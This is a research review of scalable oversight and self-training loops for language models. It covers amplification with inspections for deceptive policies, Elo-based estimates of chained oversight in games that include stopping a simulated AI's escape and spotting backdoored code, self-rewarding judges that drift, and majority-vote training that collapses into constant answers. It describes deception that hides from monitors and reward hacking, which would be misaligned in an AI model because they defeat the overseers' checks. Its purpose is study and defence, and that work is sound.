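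Jain and colleagues note that in earlier work with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors, people working with the model did not outperform the model alone. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem when an AI supervisor replaced the person. One model answered science questions or competition mathematics problems while another criticised its answers for up to four rounds. In two of eight pairings, the pair did better than either model alone. Both pairings used the same OpenAI model in the two roles, and one rose from 27% to 90% on a set of 30 problems. The other six pairs never matched their stronger model. In one case, models that scored 79% and 86% separately scored at most 61% together.

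Another recent experiment runs the whole cycle without a human overseer. *LoOPSD* (2026) builds a teacher from the current policy by looping some of its computation, trains the policy to match the teacher, and repeats. On grade-school mathematics with a tight limit on written reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 51% after six rounds, compared with 26% when the teacher had no extra computation. Several rounds also worked better than one. So a policy can improve by learning from a version of itself with extra computation, and then serve as the basis for a better teacher, at least on problems with definite answers. The experiment didn't use subquestions, and it doesn't show whether a human overseer could keep up.

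### Oversight during training

A policy that matches the team on every training question may still behave differently on others. In the worst case, it has goals of its own and gives the expected answers only while it is being tested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats flawed feedback and the pursuit of wrong goals in unfamiliar situations as separate problems, and relies on amplified oversight only for the first.

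Hubinger proposes adding inspections to imitation training. Whenever the training target changes, the team checks the policy for deception and other dangerous behaviour, using attacks designed to provoke failures and tools for looking inside the network. Inspecting at these points ensures that the overseer is at least as strong as any team the policy has learned to imitate.

This does not ensure that the overseer is stronger than the policy. The policy may compress what the team does into something more capable, and Hubinger points out that it must for the method to be practical. Even a weaker policy might hide its deception if deception is easier to hide than to detect. Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule deception out. One candidate is myopia, in which the policy chooses each answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's consequences.

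Another version makes the inspection part of the training objective. The policy is trained both to imitate the team and to lower the team's estimate of the chance that the policy will do something catastrophic. Hubinger argues that training should prevent deception from developing, because a model already trying to deceive its inspectors may be too hard to catch. In its strategy, Google DeepMind is wary of training on a monitor's verdicts, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The disagreement depends on whether the team can detect the early signs of deception, since training removes the signs the team detects but favours policies whose faults it misses.

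### Chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight would succeed if each trusted system had to oversee a stronger one, which would then oversee the next. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating, and the overseer wins with probability

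1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the overseer's rating in the game and H is the opponent's. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

A model's rating in each role depends on its general ability, which the paper measures by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The paper assumes that the rating in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps.

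All the steps must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Smaller steps make each game easier but add more chances to fail. Suppose that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has an advantage of A points over an equally able opponent. The chance of bridging a gap of Δ points in n equal steps is then

[1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

Splitting the gap between overseer and model into smaller steps helps only if the game already favours the overseer. With a gap of 400 points and no advantage for the overseer, the chance of successful oversight is 9% in one step and 6% in two. With the same gap and a 400-point advantage for the overseer, the chance is 50% in one step, 58% in two and 56% in three.

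They measured the ratings by having up to 14 language models play each other in four games. The estimates below use the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
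| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much better than the others, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. Success generally falls as the gap grows. In the three games where overseers gain more from ability, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step for larger ones. Stronger models did better at planting faults mainly because more of their altered programs worked. The faults that worked were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

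These percentages are rough. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is wider than the whole range tested. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps are independent. They also prompted the models to act as opponents instead of training them to. Finally, the calculation assumes that a stronger system becomes trustworthy as soon as its overseer wins. In an amplification loop, this means assuming that training preserves the intended behaviour, which none of the four games tests.

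## AI feedback and self-rewarding: the judge measured round by round

In iterated amplification, a person helps judge at least a sample of the questions, whereas in AI feedback a language model makes the comparisons. Early systems such as Constitutional AI, from 2022, kept the judge frozen during training. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues in which training on feedback from an off-the-shelf language model worked about as well as using human feedback.

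Lee and colleagues' result suggests that their frozen judge stayed accurate enough until training stopped, since a judge that failed early should have produced a worse policy. But comparing finished policies does not show how accurate the judge was on outputs from late in training, or how much longer training could have continued. The reward model trained on human feedback was also frozen, so the comparison would miss a decline that affected both judges equally.

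### Two rounds with Llama 2

Before starting their self-rewarding loop, Yuan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 70B model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they took prompts with several answers that people had already ranked. A model scored each answer out of five with a short justification, and the team kept the evaluations that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. People therefore set the judge's initial standard, although they wrote none of the evaluations.

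In each round, the current model judged its own answers, averaging three evaluations of each. This produced 3,964 preference pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts.

GPT-4 compared each version's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It preferred the model's answer 9.94% of the time before the first round, 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, members of the team also found that later versions beat a baseline by a wider margin. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. On two tests with known answers, accuracy fell slightly, from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 57.5% to 53.1% on hard science questions. Yuan and colleagues had expected little change or a small drop, because their training prompts had little to do with these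 tests.

They also checked the judge against human rankings that they had kept out of training.

| Agreement with human rankings | Without judging examples | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers in the right order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with the whole ranking right | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 out of 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
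| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

Training on judging examples filtered by human rankings raised pairwise accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-training added another 3.0. With 541 test examples, each round's gain is roughly the size of the sampling error, although the other measures mostly moved in the same direction. The loop created no new judging examples, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved because the model became better at following instructions in general. Accuracy also depended heavily on the judging instructions. With a different scoring scale, the model trained without judging examples put only 26.6% of pairs in the right order, presumably because it gave many answers the same score.

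The table shows that fixed-set accuracy rose, but people wrote the answers in that test set. No one ranked the model's own answers, which more than doubled in length during the same two rounds. The experiment therefore does not establish that current-output accuracy did not fall. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether reward hacking could occur in the loop.

### Later runs of the same loop

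Several later papers ran plain self-rewarding again as a baseline for their own methods, mostly with smaller models:

- *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the judge as well as the policy.
- *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, which uses the model's own probabilities to judge answers.
- *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's rankings with those of the previous round.
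- *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of getting a verdict from the same model.
- *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes answers from earlier and later versions of the model.

The table gives the results for their baselines. "Win rate" is measured against a GPT-4 model and is length-controlled, meaning it is adjusted to reduce the advantage of longer answers. The CREAM rows give average accuracy on five tests with known answers instead. Starting models, prompts and evaluators differ, so the rows show trends within a run but not which run was best.

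| Plain self-rewarding in | Model | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3 8B | Win rate | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Win rate | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 | – |
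| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Win rate | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | Win rate | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | – |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Llama 3 | Accuracy | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Accuracy | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | – | – |

Two of the seven runs improved in all four rounds. The others peaked after one or two rounds or declined from the start. In the DICE paper, the Llama 3 run's score fell from 21.80 to 16.86 in its third round, below its score before any self-training.

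The Llama 2 result is the best evidence that the judge was the problem. Wang, He and colleagues repeated the run with an external judge, a specialized reward model that could also use correct answers for the training tasks. Accuracy then rose from 49.4% to 59.4% in two rounds, so the policy could learn from these prompts when the judgments were better.

Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to their third-round drop. The two runs that kept improving used new prompts each round, but the Llama 2 run that lost nine points did too, so new prompts are not enough on their own.

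### Training the judge on its own verdicts

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* notes that self-rewarding trains the policy to answer but never directly trains the judge. It gives the model a third role, as a meta-judge. The judge scores each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose scores vary most, and the meta-judge compares pairs of judgments of that answer to decide which applied the criteria better. The best and worst judgments then form a preference pair for DPO. The experiment trained the judge this way in the first two rounds and trained only the policy in the last two.

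The next table shows how well each judge agrees with human rankings and with GPT-4. In the "fixed pairs" test, every judge sees the same pairs of answers. In the "own picks" test, each judge picks the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checks whether the order is right.

| Agreement (%) | Judge training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rankings | No | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
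| Human rankings | Yes | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, fixed pairs | No | 51.5 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4, fixed pairs | Yes | 51.5 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4, own picks | No | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4, own picks | Yes | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |

The trained judge agreed best with human rankings after two rounds, then fell back to where it had started. The paper suggests that the drop came because the model's answers had become too different from human ones. The untrained judge ended slightly below its starting point. These tests are small, with 190 prompts in the human set and 170 fixed pairs, so a difference of one or two points means little.

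Agreement with GPT-4 looks better, particularly on the judge's own picks, which resemble the pairs it selects for training. The trained judge was ahead in the first three rounds, and the judges from those rounds chose the pairs for rounds two to four. This fits the policy's final win rate, which was 39.4% with judge training and 35.5% without. However, both GPT-4 tests use fixed sets of answers written by the starting model, so they do not show how the round-four judge handled round-four answers.

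The paper also contains an unusually clear case of judge drift. After two rounds of judge training, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The judge was again scoring the starting model's answers, so better answers cannot explain the rise. The judge had become more lenient because the meta-judge increasingly chose whichever judgment gave the higher score, 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, the share of cases in which it chose the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%.

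Higher scores are harmless if they all rise by the same amount, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. But scores cannot go above five, so a good answer and an excellent one end up with nearly the same score. The judge partly made up for this by giving fractional scores such as 4.75, although its instructions called for whole numbers. The paper reports that the bias towards high scores sped up saturation and that position bias kept the judge from improving further in the third round. By these tests, training the judge improved it for about two rounds but also introduced a new source of drift.

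### Length and the model's own style

Length bias can grow from round to round. If the judge favours long answers, DPO makes them more common, and the next round's candidates are longer. In Zhou and colleagues' Mistral run, answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters over three rounds. The ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-controlled rate gained only half a percentage point overall and fell in the last two rounds.

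Meta-Rewarding limits the growth in answer length by choosing pairs differently. Suppose the scores for a prompt range from 3.8 to 4.8 and the method treats the top 40% of that range as equivalent. The winner is then the shortest answer scoring at least 4.4, and the loser is the longest scoring at most 4.2. Answers stayed at around 2,000 characters, but the experiment had to widen the band from zero in the first round to 40% in the fourth. The method doesn't change the judge's scores, so the judge is still biased toward longer answers.

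DICE corrects its judge's verdicts for length. The judge uses the DPO score, which measures how much more likely the model has become to write an answer. Without the correction, winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones. Subtracting 0.023 points per character removed almost all of that difference. In a one-round test with Zephyr, this penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%, while a penalty twice as large gave only 14.4%.

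This reduced the judge's length bias but did not prevent a later decline. DICE's Llama 3 run fell from 27.55% to 20.61% in its third round, even though it also mixed in some of the original preference data to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. Length does not obviously explain the baseline's fall to 16.86% either, because Chen, Liu and colleagues found no length difference to correct when the model judged with written scores.

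The DICE paper measured its judge's accuracy only in the first round, with Zephyr. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the judge agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed 62.4% of the time. The paper did not measure the judge again in the third round, so it is unclear whether its verdicts had become worse by then.

A judge that uses the model's own probabilities favours the model's style by design. As with the reward that Fu and colleagues analysed, training can reinforce a habit whether or not it is good. The evidence is weaker for judges that write out their scores. Isolating self-preference would require giving the judge equally good answers from itself and from another model in every round, which the measurements above do not do. Familiarity with a style can also help, as the 69.8% figure suggests. Chen, Liu and colleagues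 note that separate reward models are generally better across a wider range of tasks when they have plenty of preference data.

### When the two answers become too similar

Self-rewarding can also stall because the best and worst answers to a prompt become hard to tell apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from every round to keep the standard constant. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine.

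DPO learns from that difference. Each update is proportional to

∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected),

where ∇ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make an answer more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, the two directions nearly cancel. The paper proves that the size of this expression is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. As the representations converge, the model has less and less to learn from, even if the judge always picks the better answer.

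Temporal Self-Rewarding builds preference pairs from answers produced at different stages of training. It uses the original model's worst answer as the rejected answer if it scores lower than the current model's worst. For the preferred answer, it trains a temporary "future" model for one extra step and uses that model's best answer if it scores higher than the current model's best. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for plain self-rewarding after four rounds with the same total computation. Without the future model, the method reached 25.7% after four rounds.

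This keeps the training signal strong without improving the judge, though it makes the judge's task easier because an answer from the original model is usually much worse than a current one. The risk is that the judge learns to recognize newer answers by their style. Replacing the self-judge with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge significantly improved both the plain and the temporal method, which suggests that the quality of the verdicts was still limiting them. A 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference.

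### Agreement as a sign of reliability

If nobody can check whether a judge's verdicts are correct, a developer can still check whether they agree with each other. Zhou and colleagues compared a model's written scores with the DPO score that DICE uses. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed 49.5% of the time after the first round and 52.5% after the third, close to the 50% expected by chance.

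This is the expected result if one of the judges is guessing. If two judges make unrelated errors and one is right half the time, they disagree on half the pairs, however accurate the other is. The weaker Mistral model's written judgments were right only about 50% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

The two judges also disagreed on about half of the pairs that the model had just trained on. Training had pushed the DPO score towards the previous round's written verdicts on those pairs, so Zhou and colleagues interpret the result mainly as the new written judge disagreeing with the old one. The new judge might be correcting mistakes, or both the new and old judges might be unreliable.

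The SCIR method trains the two judges to agree and uses only the pairs on which they do. With the weaker Mistral model, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.9%, against 10.7% for plain self-rewarding and 15.9% with a separate reward model. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the agreed verdicts became more accurate on RewardBench over the rounds, whereas accuracy gradually declined in plain self-rewarding. This is evidence that the judge improved, though again on a fixed test set. SCIR also added several judging prompts and a length penalty, so agreement does not account for the whole gain. In the last round, the win rate rose by 6.4 points with everything included and by 4.2 without the agreement training.

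CREAM compares the judge with the judge from the previous round. Both rank five answers to each prompt, and the consistency rate C is the average share of answer pairs that they put in the same order. If C is 0.8, the policy trains on each pair with a weight of 0.8 and on the same pair reversed with a weight of 0.2. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% probability of being better, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 100%.

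In plain self-rewarding with Llama 3, C was only 0.39 between the first two judges and 0.46 between the next two. The first pair chose the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts and the second pair for 12%, whereas random choices would match 5% of the time. With CREAM, C rose to 0.73 and then 0.92.

High consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however. A judge that always picks the longest answer has a consistency rate of 1. CREAM also makes each update more cautious, and a judge that changes less will agree more with its predecessor. The paper's convergence theorem does not guarantee accuracy either. The loop chooses labels that fit the current model and then trains the model to fit those labels, so the loss keeps falling towards a limit whether or not the labels are right.

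CREAM ranked answers more accurately than plain self-rewarding, but its accuracy never exceeded 70%. On Llama 2, it finished at 50.5% on the five tests, just above its starting point and nine points below the run with the external judge. A simpler method that only penalized movement away from the reference model finished at 48.1%, while plain self-rewarding fell to 40.1%. The penalty alone was therefore enough to prevent most of the damage in this run. CREAM's more accurate rankings may explain some of its 2.4-point lead over the simpler method.

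### Experiments from 2026

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) is the closest to a recent replication. When Qwen3-4B judged its own answers to grade-school math problems, the share it accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The same happened to a lesser degree with Llama 3.1 8B.

*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) compared a frozen judge with one that changed along with the policy, both based on Llama 3 8B. The judge describes what an answer lacks, and the score is the similarity between that description and the answer. This scoring method cut the share of tied pairs to 2%, from 43% with ordinary ratings. The training loss fell by 0.0059 with the frozen judge and by 0.0033 with the changing one. But the loss only measures how well the policy fits the judge's preferences, so it doesn't show which judge was more accurate. A changing judge is harder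 to fit even if it is getting better.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) reports a result more favourable to self-judging. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned almost as much from its own judgments as from those of larger models, including one with 30 billion parameters. The paper compared trained policies on four sets of open-ended questions but did not track the judge's accuracy over time. The models trained in all three papers had at most 8 billion parameters and were far less capable than the best current models. A stronger model would probably start as a better judge, but its errors might also be harder to find.

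## Majority vote as the judge

Self-rewarding depends on a model that can recognize a good answer. Majority voting instead uses the policy's most common answer to a question as the label, and training rewards the outputs that match it. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. *SeRL* (2025) notes that it may not suit writing tasks or mathematical proofs, although many knowledge questions can be turned into multiple-choice ones.

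### When the vote beats a single answer

Take two invented questions that the policy gets right 40% of the time. They differ only in how its errors are spread.

| Invented question | Right answer | Wrong answers | How often a vote of 32 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 40% | Six, with 10% each | About 97% |
| One tempting error | 40% | One, with 60% | About 13% |

With more samples, the vote's accuracy on a question approaches 100% if the right answer is the most common one and 0% if a wrong answer is more common. Over many questions, the accuracy of a large vote is therefore the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority, so the vote marks them as wrong.

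*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This is another case of sharpening and has the same ceiling. *SeRL* expresses the ceiling in terms of votes, stating that after one iteration, single-answer accuracy on the training questions cannot exceed the majority vote's accuracy before training.

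*SeRL* also suggests that further iterations could raise the ceiling. This would work only if training on some questions changes the votes on others, and there is evidence that it does. Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), a 2025 method, uses votes as the reward in reinforcement learning. After a model was trained this way on test questions without seeing the answers, a vote among its answers was somewhat more accurate than a vote among the original model's, and the gain was larger on larger test sets. At first, training also improved the quality of the feedback for the next iteration, which means the judge did get better.

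But the vote's advantage disappears as training succeeds. Once the policy gives the same answer all 32 times, a single answer is as good as the vote and the generation-verification gap is zero. Every output then earns the same reward, so common training algorithms have nothing to learn from. The loop can continue only on questions where the policy's answers still vary.

### Collapse on a hard training set

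The main SRT experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. It answered each question 32 times and trained on three sets of problems. Early in training, its gains were comparable to those of a model trained on the correct answers.

On DAPO, a large and difficult set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the reward for agreement and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The developers read the outputs and found random strings of tokens followed by the same final answer, such as 1, whatever the question.

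This behaviour is optimal under the reward. With many samples, the average reward on a question x is

max over answers a of π(a | x),

which is the probability of the policy's favourite answer. A policy that answers every question correctly 70% of the time earns 0.7. One that always answers 1 earns the maximum of 1.0. A perfect policy would also earn 1.0, so the reward does not favour the constant answer over the truth. It simply can't tell them apart, and the constant answer is far easier to learn because it requires no work on the question.

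The model may have improved for hundreds of steps before collapsing because the answer 1 earns no reward when another answer wins the vote. On easy questions, the correct answer gets most of the votes, so training doesn't reinforce a tendency to answer 1. On hard questions, the votes are scattered. If the most common other answer gets 10% of them and the policy answers 1 about 12% of the time regardless of the question, 1 becomes the label. Training on that label makes 1 slightly more likely on other questions too. This explanation is only plausible, but it fits the fact that the model collapsed earlier on DAPO than on MATH-12K, which is easier.

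It also fits what happened when the developers changed the set-up:

- **Easier questions.** They trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. The policy kept improving through three passes over the data and came close to the result of training on true answers for the whole set. It did not matter much whether they selected the questions by true accuracy or by how large a share of the vote the winner had, which requires no labels.
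- **Frozen labels.** They took the votes once, from the original model, and stored them. Training became much more stable and performance was comparable to SRT's. Against stored labels, a constant answer earns a reward only where the label happens to match it.
- **Very few questions.** On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the policy ended up giving nearly every question a single fixed answer of its own, but accuracy stayed high. The developers suggest that a small set soon stops supplying any signal, whereas a large one keeps presenting fresh questions on which the policy can learn to agree with itself.

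The result with frozen labels weakens the case for a judge that changes with the policy, because fresh votes in that run added little accuracy and a great deal of risk. A developer who keeps the changing vote can still track accuracy on a small labelled set and stop training when it is near its peak.

It is still uncertain how general the collapse is. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found the same pattern with rewards other than votes. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) also reports a rise followed by a collapse in self-training, but explicitly does not claim the pattern is universal across training algorithms, model families or tasks. More compute alone is unlikely to help such a loop, because the constant answer stays optimal however long training lasts.

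### Label accuracy when the questions get harder

Some loops also generate their own questions. In R-Zero, one copy of a model learns to write questions near the limit of what another copy, the solver, can answer. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. As the solver improves, the questions should become harder, and majority votes are least reliable on hard questions.

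In *AERO*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each round, the model writes 1,000 questions and answers each one 16 times. The training loop keeps the questions whose answers disagree moderately, since near-unanimity means there is little to learn and very scattered answers suggest guessing.

AERO labels questions using a check called independent counterfactual correction instead of a majority vote. It takes the two most common answers to a question, tells the model that each is suspected to be wrong, and has it solve the problem again from each one. If the two new solutions agree, their answer becomes the label. Otherwise AERO does not use the question to train the solver. The table compares both kinds of label with answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

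| Round | Majority vote agrees with DeepSeek-R1 | Counterfactual correction agrees with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00% | 72.27% |
| 2 | 62.32% | 74.97% |
| 3 | 44.53% | 64.53% |
| 4 | 43.28% | 61.04% |
| 5 | 35.06% | 50.91% |

Gao, Ma and colleagues attribute the decline to the harder questions. Harder questions could halve the vote's accuracy even if the model had become better at every individual question. The size of the decline is uncertain because DeepSeek-R1, which supplied the reference answers, probably also makes more mistakes as the questions get harder. The advantage of counterfactual correction may also come partly from selection, since it gives no label when its two solutions disagree, and those are likely to be the hardest cases.

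Poor labels did less damage than one might expect from these figures. The same model averaged 45.7 on nine tests before training, 48.5 after training with the full AERO system, and 46.9 after training with votes in place of counterfactual correction. However, each trained score is the best of five rounds, so a decline towards the end would not show.

In its published results, R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy from 78.0% to 82.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 52.0% to 61.7% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. AERO reached 82.2% and 62.7% with the same starting model. These are separate experiments with different training procedures, but they also give little sign that better labels led to much better performance on mathematics.

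One reason may be that a wrong label is not always harmful. If the policy's errors are scattered across many answers, few of its outputs will match a wrong label, so training will reward few of them. The damage is greatest when a wrong answer is common, which is also when the vote is most likely to choose it.

### Some true answers and a fixed pool

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Its method, EasyRL, starts with 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with true answers and 18,000 harder ones without. The model first trains on the labelled problems. It then answers each unlabelled problem twice, and if the two answers match, the problem joins the training set with that answer as its label. If they differ but uncertainty is moderate, the model reflects on its answers and settles on one. It leaves the remaining problems for the next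 round. The labelled problems stay in the training data throughout.

In EasyRL, label accuracy on the unlabelled pool rose steadily over three rounds for both the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. This is consistent with AERO's decline because the papers measured different things. EasyRL keeps the same pool of problems, so its measurement resembles fixed-set accuracy, while AERO uses new questions every round, so its measurement is closer to current-output accuracy.

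EasyRL's problems got only slightly harder. On a ten-point difficulty scale, the pool averaged 6.9, while the problems selected in the third round averaged 7.0 for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger one.

Agreement filters remove scattered errors much more effectively than shared ones. In the invented example with scattered errors, two answers match 22% of the time, and 73% of those matches are right. With one tempting error, they match 52% of the time, and only 31% of those matches are right. If a training set contained equal numbers of both kinds of question, 43% of the labels that passed the filter would be right, hardly better than the 40% for single answers. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid rewarding shared mistakes by using the whole distribution of answers and penalizing overconfident ones.

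For EasyRL, the filter mattered at least as much as the initial training on true answers. The next table shows average accuracy on six tests.

| Version of EasyRL | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.9 | 47.2 |
| No initial training on true answers | 34.9 | 43.7 |
| No filtering of labels | 31.6 | 43.3 |
| One round of labelling instead of several | 34.7 | 45.6 |

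The second row leaves out the initial training but may still include the labelled problems mixed into later rounds, so it doesn't show how the loop would do with no true answers.

On five mathematics tests, the 7B model's average rose from 38.5 to 45.3, 46.6 and 50.6 over three rounds. The final score is slightly better than the 49.5 from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers to all 20,000 problems. But the third round's gain is much less certain than the first's, because nearly all of it comes from two small tests, on which the model solved four more problems out of 30 and two more out of 40.

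### A supervisor for the questions

When a loop writes its own questions, the questions can be faulty as well as the labels. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained models that work with both images and text. One copy of the model writes a question about an image, another answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If c is the share of answers that match the label, the question-writer's reward for difficulty is the smaller of c and 1 − c, which is highest when half of the answers match.

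The question-writer can easily earn this reward by asking for something the image does not show, such as a physical quantity that the solver can only guess. Without further checks, the share of questions that were both valid and correctly labelled fell below 10% in the later stages. The question-writer raised its reward by making the solver's answers disagree, and the majority vote then attached confident labels to meaningless questions. In SRT, by contrast, the policy raised its reward by agreeing with itself too much.

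RISE adds a supervisor, which is the current solver with different instructions. It checks whether the question can be answered from the image and whether the answer that won the vote is correct. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.17 on seven tests. Its average rose slightly after training with the supervisor but collapsed after training without it.

| Average score | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps |
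|---|---|---|---|
| Roles alternate quickly, no supervisor | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Roles alternate slowly, no supervisor | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Roles alternate quickly, with supervisor | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Full RISE, which also balances types of question | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

The second row shows that poor questions did not always cause a collapse within 60 steps. Switching quickly between training the question-writer and the solver sped up learning, but it also gave the question-writer more chances to exploit the latest solver.

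Xu and colleagues also measured the supervisor's accuracy during training, using another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, as the reference. In a run with Qwen3-VL, the supervisor caught about 90% of bad samples, and about 70% of the samples it rejected were actually bad. Neither figure clearly declined. If half of the candidates were bad, filtering at these rates would produce a training set that is 86% good but discard nearly 40% of the good samples. That loss is acceptable when more candidates are easy to generate.

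The supervisor has the same weights as the solver, so it probably misses many of the same errors. It helps because it checks whether the problem makes sense, which a vote cannot do. It is less clear that the supervisor provides an independent check on ordinary reasoning mistakes, because it might accept the same wrong answers as the solver.

### What separates the loops that held up

No experiment varied difficulty, filtering and true answers separately across all of these systems, but together they narrow down the explanation.

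| Loop | Questions | Filter | True answers in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRT on all of DAPO | Fixed set, many of them hard | None | None | Rise, then collapse |
| SRT on the easiest third | Fixed set, easier | By difficulty | None | Stable for three passes |
| AERO | Written by the model, harder each round | Moderate disagreement and matching corrections | None | Labels get worse, test scores mostly rise |
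| EasyRL | Fixed pool, selected problems slightly harder each round | Matching answers or reflection | 2,000 easy problems | Labels improve on the pool |
| RISE | Written by the model | Moderate agreement and a supervisor | None | Scores rise for 60 steps |

In the stable runs, something limited how freely the policy could choose its own labels: easy questions on which the right answer already wins the vote, labels that training cannot change, or a further test that a label must pass. A run of this length can be stable without true answers, as SRT on easy questions and RISE were. Filtering is not always necessary either, because freezing the labels also stabilized SRT. True answers to easy problems are a stronger limit, because a policy that always answers 1 would immediately lose reward on them.

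The short runs limit this conclusion. EasyRL ran for three rounds, AERO for five, and RISE for 60 steps, whereas SRT on DAPO kept improving for hundreds of steps before it collapsed. Steps in different systems are not equivalent, but a few good rounds do not rule out a later failure.

### Why the gains run out without a collapse

A loop can also stall while its answers remain sensible. Song and colleagues studied this using a prompted model as the judge instead of a majority vote. They measured the generation-verification gap by sampling 128 answers to each question, having the judge check each answer once, and keeping those that passed a threshold.

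When the judge wrote out its reasoning, the gap closed in two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. It closed after one round when the judge gave only the probability that an answer was correct. In the first round, the two smallest models gained more accuracy than the gap could account for, because training also taught them to put their answers in the required format. A rise in test scores can therefore overstate how much a model has learned from its judge.

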